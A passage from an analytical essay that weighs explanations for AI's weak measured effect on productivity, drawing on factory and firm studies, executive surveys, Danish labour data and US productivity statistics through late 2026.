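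The third row is a delayed gain of the kind the J-curve argument describes, since the firm has to pay for retraining before it benefits. But the firm can get this gain only because it controls the slow step. The economist Tyler Cowen is more concerned with steps that firms do not control. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025), he imagines that AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs. The number of new drugs would then depend on how many the US regulator can approve, which drug companies cannot change by reorganising themselves.

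Cowen estimates that AI will add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, though he calls this "very much a guess". According to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), he repeated the figure in January 2026, arguing that about half the American economy (government, nonprofits, higher education and healthcare) resists change. If that half gains nothing, the other half must grow one percentage point faster each year to produce the gain he estimates.

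The slow half's share of the economy also tends to rise. As the products of more productive industries get cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to industries that have not improved, which economists call cost disease. If the slow part grew from 50% to 60% of the economy, the same extra point in the rest would add 0.4 points nationally instead of 0.5.

Cowen thinks people will often be the weak step even where firms do use AI. He borrows the O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the worst performer determines the quality of the whole process. If a person has to work with an AI system, much of the system's extra intelligence may go to waste. Acemoglu's essay gives the example of software engineers, who often spend a lot of time debugging code that AI wrote.

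Cowen also argues from history. New technologies usually spread more slowly than informed observers expect, though he thinks AI will spread faster than electricity did. American growth has also stayed close to 2% a year through very different periods. He admits that he can't fully explain this, so it is a weak basis for ruling out change. But the 1920s do support him, because manufacturing surged while TFP across the whole private economy grew much more slowly.

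Half a percentage point a year is still far more than Acemoglu expects. It adds up to about 5% over ten years. If growth would otherwise be 2% a year, the economy would be about 16% larger after thirty years than it would be without the extra growth. Cowen adds that his views don't rest on pessimism about what AI models can do, so someone who accepts his argument could expect very capable AI soon and still expect modest growth.

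Others have reached similar or higher figures. In *AI로 향후 10년간 노동생산성 연 1.8%P 상승"…화이트칼라 타격*, 권 (2026) reported from the American Economic Association's January meeting that Matthias Schief, an OECD economist, expects AI to add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to American TFP growth. McCrory estimated that existing models would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years if people used them across the economy. He acknowledged that this estimate could be too high because of bottlenecks, or too low because models may improve.

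If American growth stayed at least one percentage point above its earlier trend for several years, and data-centre construction did not explain the increase, that would be evidence against Cowen's view. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that spending on AI infrastructure raises GDP whether or not anyone gains from using AI.

Brynjolfsson thinks such a change is beginning. He argued in February 2026 that the American economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", though he co-founded a company that helps businesses introduce AI. His J-curve model also implies a reply to the bottleneck argument, that a bottleneck gives people a reason to invest in removing it. Line shafts were a bottleneck, and manufacturers eventually built factories without them. This reply is convincing for staffing and office routines but weaker for drug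 approval or university governance, where the people who could remove the bottleneck may gain little by doing so.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make slow change central to their account of AI. They call electricity and the internet normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI's effects to arrive in much the same way as those of earlier technologies, and they reject the idea of AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species.

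*AI as Normal Technology* divides the process into three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns these into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. During diffusion, people and organisations take up the products and adapt to them. Test scores measure progress in the first stage. In slides of the same title, Narayanan adds that there is a large gap between models and products, and that evaluating a model can't tell us whether a product is useful.

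The stages run at different speeds. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions, organisations and regulators can change only so fast. A hospital that wants to use a diagnostic system may need evidence from its own patients, a regulator's approval and trained staff. A better model might strengthen the evidence, but patients' outcomes would still take as long to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that the effects would suddenly arrive once AI passed some level of capability.

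This view and the J-curve argument both predict weak productivity figures today, but they differ on later growth. Suppose AI eventually raises productivity by 10%, with adoption spread evenly over 40 years. Productivity growth is then about a quarter of a percentage point higher each year. After ten years the figures show a gain of 2.5%, which is the full gain so far. There is no stock of unrecorded assets that will pay off later, so there is no reason to expect measured growth to catch up.

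| | J-curve | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| True gain so far | Larger than the figures suggest | About what the figures suggest |
| Reason for weak figures | Firms are building assets that nobody records | People, institutions and safety demands slow each new use |
| Measured growth later | Above true growth for some years | Close to true growth throughout |

National figures cannot yet show whether a J-curve explains AI's weak measured effects. Ma (2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who wrote in February that there may be a J-curve for AI, then added "Maybe not." Evidence of what firms spend on reorganising would help more, since the J-curve argument holds only if that spending is large and growing fast.

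Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity is compatible with a surge in productivity. Electric power spread slowly under the same kinds of limits, yet American manufacturing productivity jumped in the 1920s. Adoption is rarely steady, so even a normal technology may bring its largest gains within a decade or so. That growth would be real, whereas some of the later growth in the J-curve is a measurement error that reverses an earlier understatement.

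*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. A gradual start is indeed weak evidence of continuity, because a technology that later broke with precedent could begin the same way.

Fast adoption in the fields Narayanan and Kapoor consider slowest would be stronger evidence against their view. If hospitals or courts in several countries let AI systems decide serious cases without human review within a few years of the systems becoming capable of it, the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe would be much weaker than they think.

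Those who expect delayed gains can reply that such limits are temporary, because institutions reorganise too. British factories, for example, caught up with American ones in electricity use after Parliament reorganised the supply. But catching up took more than ten years, and the productivity gain was still far smaller than America's.

### Gordon's doubts about digital technology

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, doubts that any digital technology can match the great inventions of the century after 1870. Electric power, cars and running water changed almost every part of daily life, and most of those changes could happen only once. He thinks computers mainly changed communication, entertainment and office work. If he is right, AI may well be useful without returning growth to its mid-twentieth-century pace.

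The record since the 1970s supports Gordon's view. Delo's *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije* notes that American productivity has had only one short burst since then, in the computer era. Gordon has a public bet with Brynjolfsson about productivity growth in the 2020s. A burst that lasted well beyond ten years and reached most industries would be hard to reconcile with Gordon's view.

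Supporters of the J-curve could object that Gordon judges computers by official figures that leave out unrecorded assets. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected the figures, the slowdown after 2004 became larger. Supporters could make a better case with David's comparison to the dynamo, since anyone who judged electricity by its results up to 1900 would have badly underestimated it.

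## Whether firms that adopt AI show early losses and later gains

The competing explanations for AI's weak measured effects imply different patterns in individual firms. If slow reorganisation is the cause, firms that adopt AI should become less productive at first, spend visibly on reorganising and then recover. If AI systems lack abilities that jobs require, firms should gain little until better systems arrive, even if they reorganise well. If AI's true effect is small, firms should see modest gains and no surge later.

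*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test. It uses confidential Census Bureau records to study American manufacturers that adopted AI before today's language models existed. Brynjolfsson, one of the four economists who wrote it, also helped develop the model whose prediction it tests. The December 2025 draft is still preliminary.

### How the factory study measured AI use

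In 2021 the Census Bureau asked the managers of about 28,500 manufacturing plants whether they used AI in six functions, including quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting. It also asked about specific technologies, such as AI-enabled robots and machine vision, which can spot defective products from pictures. McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into an index of AI use. Only about 23% of American plants used any AI.

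They report most results for one standard deviation more AI use, a common measure of how much plants differ. Because most plants used no AI, a plant one standard deviation above the average is clearly an AI user.

A second dataset covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms, with their AI use in 2017, their output in 2012 and 2017, and their growth from 2017 to 2021. McElheran and colleagues assume that almost no firm used AI in 2012, so they treat a firm's AI use in 2017 as the amount it adopted over the previous five years.

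### Lower productivity at plants with more AI

Plants with more AI produced more in 2021, but mostly because they were larger. The table shows how the difference in value added (output minus the cost of materials and other purchases) changes as McElheran and colleagues adjust for other differences between plants. Each row keeps the adjustments in the rows above it.

| Adjustment added | Value added with one standard deviation more AI |
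|---|---|
| Other data-analysis tools | 10% higher |
| Computers and cloud services | 8% higher |
| Size, industry, energy use, and whether the firm has other plants | No clear difference |
| Management practices, staff education and type of production | No clear difference |
| Age of the plant | No clear difference |
| Machinery and other capital | 1.33% lower |

The last row shows a difference in TFP, because it adjusts for both labour and capital. The difference is small and only just statistically significant, and it appears only after the adjustment for capital, because plants with more AI had more machinery but not correspondingly more output. They may not yet have learned to use the extra equipment well, or it may never earn back its cost.

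This comparison might understate the loss from AI, because well-run firms often adopt new technology first. Chatterji and colleagues found a similar pattern among listed American companies, where ChatGPT Enterprise customers were larger and spent more on R&D and overheads than other companies. If AI-using factories also had advantages that the data don't capture, the true loss would be larger than 1.33%.

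But the bias could also run the other way. In one of McElheran and colleagues' comparisons, plants with lower labour productivity in 2019 used slightly more AI in 2021, so some of the weakness may predate the AI. The relationship was weak, and McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) later concluded in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that earlier productivity does not predict AI use. Schroeder and Lodefalk found much the same in Denmark, where a firm's size, digital infrastructure and staff education explained adoption far better than its productivity.

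### Why the 44% loss applies to few factories

To get closer to AI's causal effect, McElheran and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that changes how much AI a plant uses but should not affect its productivity in any other way. Their instrument was whether the manager named a lack of AI expertise as a reason for delaying or avoiding AI. Plants whose managers didn't name it used 0.083 standard deviations more AI and had about 6% lower labour productivity. If AI caused that whole gap, an increase of a full standard deviation in AI use, about twelve times the difference between these plants, would cut labour productivity by more than half. The same method gives a loss of about 44% in total factor productivity (TFP) for that increase.

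This estimate applies only to marginal adopters, plants that used a lot of AI but would not have done so without expertise in it. They make up about 3% of the sample. A highly automated plant that expects large benefits will use AI anyway and hire the experts it needs. A workshop that makes one-off parts will probably not use much AI even if its manager understands the technology. Expertise doesn't change what either of them does, so the method can't measure AI's effect on them.

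Marginal adopters were 60% less likely than the average plant to be highly digitised, so they probably had poor data for training AI systems. They were also less likely to share a site with their firm's headquarters, where managers might have given them more support. A very large loss is more believable for such plants than for a typical adopter.

The size of the loss is uncertain even for marginal adopters, with a 95% range of about 13% to 65%. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, which describes an earlier draft, gives a loss of around 60 percentage points.

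The instrumental variable may also be a problem. The shares of managers who gave each reason add up to almost exactly 100%, which suggests that each manager gave only their main reason. A manager who lacked expertise but worried more about cost would then count as having enough expertise. If plants that worry about cost tend to be less productive anyway, part of the 6% gap has nothing to do with AI, and the method multiplies that part by twelve as well.

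McElheran and colleagues checked their method on workshops that make small custom orders and on firms with only one plant. In these groups, the answer about expertise did not predict AI use, so it should not predict productivity either, and they found no clear sign that it did. This is reassuring, but both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gap of 6%, so the sign of the 44% estimate is more credible than its size.

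### Disruption inside factories

McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses to costly adjustment, "not just mismeasurement". In the strict J-curve model, a firm that builds unrecorded assets only appears less productive, but these factories showed signs of real disruption. Among marginal adopters, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI added about $2.9 million to the change in unfinished goods, raised the number of industrial robots by about half and cut employment by about 43%. Many American manufacturers deliberately keep stocks of unfinished goods low, so a build-up suggests that the stages of production were no longer well coordinated.

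The losses came mainly from plants at least 25 years old. Adopting AI led these plants to abandon some established management practices, especially having ordinary workers review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. Such practices help a factory use what its workers know. McElheran and colleagues cite a study of a car plant where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to fix them for other workers in the same position. A plant that replaces such a routine with a prediction system may lose what its workers know.

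In the December draft, McElheran and colleagues attribute roughly half of older plants' TFP losses to these abandoned practices. They estimated how far the practices had declined, then used earlier research on how much such practices raise productivity to calculate a loss of about 32%, compared with a total loss of 68%. But percentage losses compound, so they can be added only on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, abandoned practices explain about 35% of the total, close to the share of roughly one third in the April draft, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025).

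If these losses were real, a later recovery would be a true improvement in productivity, but it might never come. A factory can suffer disruption and learn from it at the same time, and the study can't show how much of the loss came from useful learning.

A firm's overall loss can also be smaller than the loss at one of its plants. McElheran and colleagues estimate that labour productivity was about 40% higher at plants that did not use AI but belonged to firms that used it elsewhere. This estimate also relies on managers' answers about expertise, so its size is similarly uncertain.

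### How much the same firms recovered

The data on 55,000 firms are better evidence about timing because McElheran and colleagues could compare each firm with itself over time. Between 2012 and 2017, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with a fall of about 2% in productivity, and with lower sales and profits. Between 2017 and 2021, firms that had used more AI in 2017 grew slightly faster. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment over the four years, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in labour productivity.

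These results show an early loss in productivity and a later gain, which fits a J-curve, but the gain is less than a fifth of the loss. At that pace, firms would need more than twenty years to recover the loss. The comparison is rough, because the first figure allows for capital and the second doesn't, and growth might speed up. Still, the data end before the average firm has recovered its losses.

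The average also hides large differences by age. McElheran and colleagues estimated how the effects change as firms get older, and their results imply the following for one standard deviation more AI:

| Age of firm | Productivity, 2012–2017 | Labour productivity, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 13 years | 0% | +0.7% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.1% | 0% |

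Young firms gained productivity in both periods. The oldest firms lost productivity and had not begun to recover it. Only firms of intermediate age followed the J-curve, losing productivity at first and then recovering slightly. These figures are approximate because they assume that the effect changes smoothly with age.

The later growth may also be overstated. The estimates exclude firms that closed before 2021, some of which may have failed because of AI projects that went badly. Firms that expected to grow may have been more willing to try AI. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that their growth estimates probably have an upward bias of this kind, and that long-term effects could be "less rosy".

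The data don't record when each firm adopted AI. A firm that used it in 2017 could have started that year or four years earlier, so the 2% fall may combine new adopters' losses with older adopters' recoveries. The data can't show how long a loss lasts or when it turns into a gain.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to language models. A machine-vision system on a production line may require new cameras, robots and inspection routines, whereas an office worker can start using a chatbot in minutes. Early losses may therefore be smaller with chatbots. But firms that use chatbots mainly to draft emails haven't reorganised around AI yet, and their disruption may come later.

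### Gains that executives see before revenue does

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 financial executives at American companies between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). The median company had 118 employees and revenue of $46 million. More than half of the companies had already invested in AI.

Baslandze and colleagues measured productivity in two ways. They asked executives how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, then subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue. If AI raised a company's revenue by 2% and its employment by 0.5%, for instance, the implied gain in revenue per worker is 1.5%.

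| Average effect attributed to AI | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, as executives perceived it | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Revenue per worker, implied by their other answers | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap between perceived and implied gains probably reflects a delay before better work brings in more revenue. They point out that in each of four broad sectors, the perceived gain for 2025 was about the same as the implied gain that executives expected for 2026, which would fit a delay of about a year. However, both numbers come from the same executives, the second is a forecast, and nobody compared either with the companies' accounts.

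Other causes would produce the same gap. Executives may overestimate how much AI helps. Staff may spend the time they save on work that customers don't pay for. Competition could force companies to pass on their savings as lower prices, so that output per worker rises but revenue per worker doesn't. Only the last of these implies a real gain that would never appear in revenue figures.

The survey shows no early loss. The average implied gain for 2025 was positive in every sector, from about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services to about 0.8% in finance. But executives reported only on 2025 and their expectations for 2026, so a loss in an earlier year would not appear. They may also attribute disruption from AI to other causes, because gains are easier to link to AI than losses.

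The survey also provides rare figures on ordinary firms' AI spending. The median firm expected to invest $35,000 in 2026, less than 0.1% of median revenue. Even if each dollar came with nine dollars of unrecorded training and reorganisation, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed for software, the total would be under 1% of revenue. At a typical firm, unrecorded investment could therefore hide a small productivity gain but not a large one. Some firms spend far more, and the median firm expected to spend much more in 2026 than in 2025.

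Companies that stressed reorganisation did not report larger gains either. Implied gains were highest where executives said they had invested in AI to improve products or reach customers. Companies that stressed workforce training had no higher gains than others in 2025 and did not expect higher gains than others in 2026. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that benefits from training and reorganisation take longer to appear, as the J-curve argument predicts, but their data can't distinguish a late benefit from no benefit.

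### Danish and European firms after ChatGPT

Data on generative AI are better in Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to official records of pay, hours and employment. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) studied 11 occupations that chatbots are likely to affect, including software developers, teachers and office clerks. Its survey in late 2024 reached 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The study compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared, and did the same for workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

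They found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users, for people who reported large productivity benefits, and at workplaces that combined encouragement with company chatbots and training. At those workplaces, 28% of workers used chatbots daily and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day.

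Chatbots had begun to change people's work. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI policies had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, compared with 8% elsewhere. These tasks included checking AI output and writing rules for using AI. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard found wide adoption, investment in training and no measurable economic effect, which they describe as the hallmarks of the low point of a J-curve.

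Their results do not fully support that description. They had firms' financial data only up to 2022, so they could not test whether productivity rose or fell. Earnings and hours are weak substitutes for productivity data, since an employer may keep the gains from faster work or bear the costs of disruption without changing anyone's pay. The study supports the prediction that firms reorganise early, but does not test whether they become less productive.

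A second Danish study reaches a different result on employment. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *Prompting Change*, a set of preliminary slides, compared firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms in the same industry and size group that never adopted it. After two years, employment at the adopters was about 8% below the level their earlier growth implied, while average hourly wages were unchanged. The shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than more dismissals, and was concentrated among workers under 30 and the highly educated.

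The two studies measure different things, which may explain why they disagree. Humlum and Vestergaard looked at chatbots in 11 occupations up to December 2024, while Bonin and colleagues looked at any kind of AI across whole firms, with employment records into 2025. Bonin and colleagues also compared each firm with its own past trend. Firms that had grown unusually fast before 2023 may have slowed for reasons other than AI, although the comparison with similar firms should remove part of this problem.

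An 8% shortfall in employment is consistent with either a loss or a gain in productivity. If the adopters employed fewer people but sold as much as they otherwise would have, output per worker rose. If they hired less because sales were weak or AI projects had gone badly, output per worker may not have risen. Bonin and colleagues do not report output or productivity.

One large study finds a gain where the J-curve argument would predict an early loss. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues matched survey and financial data for more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. They used adoption rates among comparable American firms as an instrumental variable for adoption in Europe, and estimate that AI raised labour productivity by 4%. That estimate would be too high if the kinds of firm that adopted AI early were also doing well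 on both sides of the Atlantic for other reasons.

The 4% gain doesn't directly contradict the American factory results. It is an average effect on the level of productivity and doesn't track firms in the years after adoption, so it could include firms that have already recovered from an early loss. Young American manufacturers also gained early. But the 4% gain does count against the idea that an initial loss is normal for most firms.

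### Results that missing abilities would also explain

The prediction that firms reorganise when they adopt AI has the broadest support, with signs of it in American factories and Danish workplaces. Evidence of an early loss is limited to older manufacturers using older kinds of AI, and evidence of a later recovery is weaker still. No study has followed firms that adopted generative AI through both a fall in productivity and a recovery.

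Patel's explanation, that AI systems lack abilities that jobs require, accounts for much of the same evidence. If chatbots made mistakes that someone had to catch, Danish firms would create new tasks in AI oversight. Checking might then use up much of the time saved, leaving pay and hours the same. Executives could also see AI speed up particular tasks while company revenue hardly changed, because people still had to do the rest of the job.

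Companies' reasons for not investing in AI support both explanations for its weak measured effects. Among the companies in Baslandze and colleagues' survey that had not invested by the end of 2025, 42% considered the technology too immature, and 36% said their staff weren't trained to use it. The first reason better fits the explanation that AI lacks the necessary abilities, and the second better fits slow reorganisation. However, executives who haven't invested in AI are not the best judges of what it can do.

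Even the abandoned practices at older factories can be interpreted in two ways, and both may be true. On the J-curve account, managers dismantled a working system before they had learned to run the new one. On Patel's account, the AI system could not learn from daily experience as the workers had, so removing the workers' routines took away knowledge it could not replace.

Missing abilities alone explain the age differences less easily. Young and old firms could buy broadly similar technology, yet young firms gained and old ones lost, so something about the older firms must have mattered, such as their existing routines or equipment. This is the best firm-level evidence for the J-curve argument's central claim that organisation affects what a technology is worth, even though young firms show no J-curve.

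Even a later recovery would not show that reorganisation caused the gains, because AI systems improve while firms reorganise. Machine vision was better in 2021 than in 2017, so early adopters could have grown faster because they learned to use their systems or because they bought better ones. A clearer test would compare firms that use the same systems but adopted them at different times. If firms that had used them longer were more productive, reorganisation or learning would be the likelier cause. Danish researchers could come close to this test, because Bonin and colleagues have yearly surveys of AI use and can link them to firms' balance sheets up to 2024.

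## What US productivity figures show since 2022

American labour productivity has grown faster since 2022 than it did in the 2010s, and Brynjolfsson has argued that the faster growth is the rising part of the J-curve. National productivity figures come out every quarter, so they are available sooner than studies of firms, which take years to complete.

### Growth by year and by quarter

The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures output per hour in nonfarm business, which produces about three quarters of American GDP. The March edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives these annual growth rates:

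| Year | Output | Hours worked | Labour productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| 2022 | 2.5% | 4.0% | −1.5% |
| 2023 | 3.1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 2.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

The fall in 2022 probably had little to do with technology. When restaurants and hotels closed in 2020, many jobs with low output per hour dropped out of the average, so measured productivity rose even though the remaining workers were producing no more per hour. When those jobs came back, measured productivity fell. Chad Syverson, who developed the J-curve model with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, treats most of this swing as a measurement effect in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Economic Innovation Group, August 2026), so he looks at growth from mid-2022 onwards.

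The quarterly figures below are annualised, so a figure of 3.6% means productivity rose about 0.9% in three months. The Bureau revises them as better data arrive, sometimes by more than a percentage point.

| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| October to December 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| January to March 2026 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| April to June 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
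| July to September 2026 | 3.6% | no revision yet |

The revisions to the first three quarters come from the Bureau's March and August releases, and the last two rows from its November release, as The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported. The 3.6% figure was well above the 2.9% that economists had forecast, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *US-Produktivität wächst im 3Q viel stärker als erwartet* (2026). It may be revised upwards, because the Commerce Department has since raised its estimate of GDP growth for the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, as RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reported three weeks later.

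Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* warns that single quarters are a poor guide to the trend. US productivity rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Since the end of 2019 it has risen by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. That is a clear improvement, but it only returns productivity growth to its long-run rate, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts at an average of 2.1% a year since 1947.

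The trend also depends on the starting date. Syverson finds growth of about 2.2% a year from mid-2022. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, starts at the beginning of 2023 and gets 2.7% a year up to the third quarter of 2025. Anyone arguing that AI has transformed productivity growth can make the change look considerably larger by starting six months later.

### The claim that a harvest phase has begun

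*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) summarises the argument Brynjolfsson made in the Financial Times in February 2026. The Bureau had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters expected fourth-quarter GDP growth of 3.7%. Growing output with fewer workers than previously estimated means higher productivity. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity had grown by roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade, and concluded that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase".

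The revision removed 403,000 jobs from US payrolls of roughly 159 million, lowering employment by about a quarter of one per cent. It could therefore add only about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth over the year. The rest of the 2.7% depended on strong output, but fourth-quarter output was weaker than forecasters expected. The Bureau put that quarter's growth in nonfarm business output at 2.6% in March and at only 1.3% by August.

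The official figure for productivity growth in 2025 is now 2.1%. Some of the difference from Brynjolfsson's estimate may come from how annual growth is measured. The Bureau's annual figure compares average productivity in 2025 with the average in 2024. Comparing the last quarter of each year instead gave 2.8% in the March data. For the business sector including farms, this fourth-quarter measure has also fallen, from 2.8% in the March data to 2.5% in August.

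Brynjolfsson said at the time that he would need several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend. Productivity growth has averaged about 2.0% in the four quarters published since then, slightly below the rate since 2019. The improvement of the past few years has continued, but the figures don't show a faster phase beginning in 2025.

Hiring has also recovered, which weakens the claim that the economy is growing without adding workers. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers added 86,000 jobs a month from January to October 2026, up from 9,700 a month in 2025. It attributes the weak hiring of 2025 partly to uncertainty about trade policy. Tighter immigration rules and retirements had also reduced the number of people looking for work, so the weak hiring is not necessarily evidence that AI replaced workers.

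Brynjolfsson and Rock, two of the three economists behind the J-curve, would gain if executives believed that AI's benefits had begun to arrive. They are among the co-founders of Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI. This commercial interest doesn't make Brynjolfsson's arithmetic wrong, and he published his model years before the current AI boom.

### Whether AI caused the faster growth

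Syverson is more cautious than his co-author. He doubts that AI alone started the pickup in productivity growth, because AI investment was still very small compared with the economy at the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several months after the pickup began. Syverson accepts that AI may be contributing now, since businesses have adopted it faster and spending on AI infrastructure was large enough to show up in national statistics by 2025.

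Syverson points to the pandemic as another possible cause of the faster growth. As the economy reopened, Americans changed jobs unusually often and started many new businesses. Both can raise productivity by moving people to firms that make better use of them, and the timing fits. He argues that AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the faster growth lasts. That is reasonable if the pandemic's effects fade, but other causes could replace them. For example, tighter immigration rules may reduce the number of people in low-wage jobs, which would raise average output per hour without any change in technology.

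Rock explains the timing differently, as McAfee reports in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026). He thinks the AI that now shows up in national productivity is mostly the machine learning of the 2010s, such as systems that make predictions or recognise images, and that generative AI is too new to show up yet. If so, AI could have started the acceleration before ChatGPT. But a large effect from older AI is hard to believe given the factory study by McElheran and colleagues, which found that most plants used none in 2021 and that the later gains at firms that used more of it were tiny.

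Executives' estimates also suggest that AI played a modest role. If the surveys by Baslandze and colleagues and by Yotzov and colleagues are roughly right for the whole economy, AI contributed between 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. The upper figure would explain most of the 0.7-point improvement since the 2010s, but it applies only to 2025, three years after the improvement began.

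### Comparing industries

If AI were the cause, productivity growth should have improved most in the industries that use it most. Syverson tests this by measuring how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth changed between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025. He then compares that change with the share of the sector's firms that used AI in 2025, weighted by employment. This share was highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants.

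Sectors that used more AI improved more on average, but the relationship is too weak to rule out chance. Retail is the main exception, because its productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers used AI. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance, but Syverson admits that excluding it is statistically shaky. Retail is also useful evidence because it shows that something other than AI was raising productivity in a large part of the economy.

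Even a strong relationship would be hard to interpret. Firms in finance and information could also move to remote work and digital services more easily during the pandemic, so the industries that use AI most may just be those that already depended most on computers. Most of the years in the comparison also came before businesses widely used generative AI.

Ma quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who sees a large AI effect in information and communications technology. Output in these industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Brown acknowledges that earlier job cuts followed overhiring in the pandemic, but notes that firms kept cutting staff while business boomed. These industries also sell AI, so their output would grow in an AI boom even if their customers gained nothing from the technology.

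Manufacturing has had no comparable boom. Its labour productivity has grown by about 0.5% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 2.1% a year since 1987. The 2.0% rise in 2025 was the largest since 2010, but growth had slowed to 0.9% over the year to the second quarter of 2026. In the 1920s, by contrast, productivity growth accelerated in almost every branch of manufacturing, the sector where the effects of electricity were clearest.

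### More equipment or better use of it

The J-curve is about TFP, which excludes gains from added equipment, so TFP is a better test of the harvest claim than labour productivity. For example, if capital per hour grew by 5% a year and capital's share of income were 30%, the extra equipment would account for 1.5 percentage points of a 2.2% rise in labour productivity, and TFP for the other 0.7.

Labour productivity and TFP may have diverged recently. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*, reports on a May brief in which economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found solid gains in labour productivity but little growth in TFP since a surge just after the pandemic. Syverson, however, writes that the patterns he finds in labour productivity also hold for TFP. The disagreement matters because if labour productivity rose mainly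 through more equipment, the rise would be a result of the investment boom, not a return on earlier reorganisation.

The San Francisco economists compare the current period to the mid-1990s, when labour productivity also accelerated before TFP did. They say the economy could be in the early stages of a boom that will become clear only in retrospect, so weak TFP growth isn't a reason to dismiss AI. They may be right, but the comparison is selective because it uses a period when a boom did follow.

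Measured TFP also rises when firms run their machines for longer or their staff work harder. Economists try to remove this effect by calculating utilisation-adjusted TFP. The adjustment could matter for 2025, when output grew by more than 2% and firms added almost no workers. Bove describes a Harvard Business Review study of 200 employees at an American technology company, where staff who saved time with AI filled it with other work, took fewer breaks and often worked longer hours. The Bureau tries to count off-the-clock hours, but if it misses some of them, extra effort will look like higher productivity.

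Building AI infrastructure further complicates the productivity figures because it counts towards GDP. Data-centre construction reached a record annual pace of $105 billion in October 2026, nearly twice its level a year earlier. But construction also requires workers, and American construction firms added 95,000 jobs between January and October. The building boom should therefore raise output per hour by less than it raises output.

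### The bet between Gordon and Brynjolfsson

Brynjolfsson wins his bet with Robert Gordon if output per hour in private nonfarm business grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. When they made the bet, Gordon put average growth in the 2010s at only 1.1%. Syverson's more recent figure for that decade is 1.5%, which makes the threshold look less demanding.

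Brynjolfsson is ahead in his bet. Productivity grew by 2.2% a year up to the third quarter of 2026, so it needs to grow by only about 1% a year for the rest of the decade for him to win. It grew faster than that even in the disappointing decade before the pandemic.

If Brynjolfsson won the bet, the result would count against Gordon's pessimism about growth, but it would not show that Brynjolfsson was right about the cause. The terms do not mention AI, so he would win even if pandemic business formation and a smaller workforce had produced the whole improvement.

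### Applying the J-curve formula to AI

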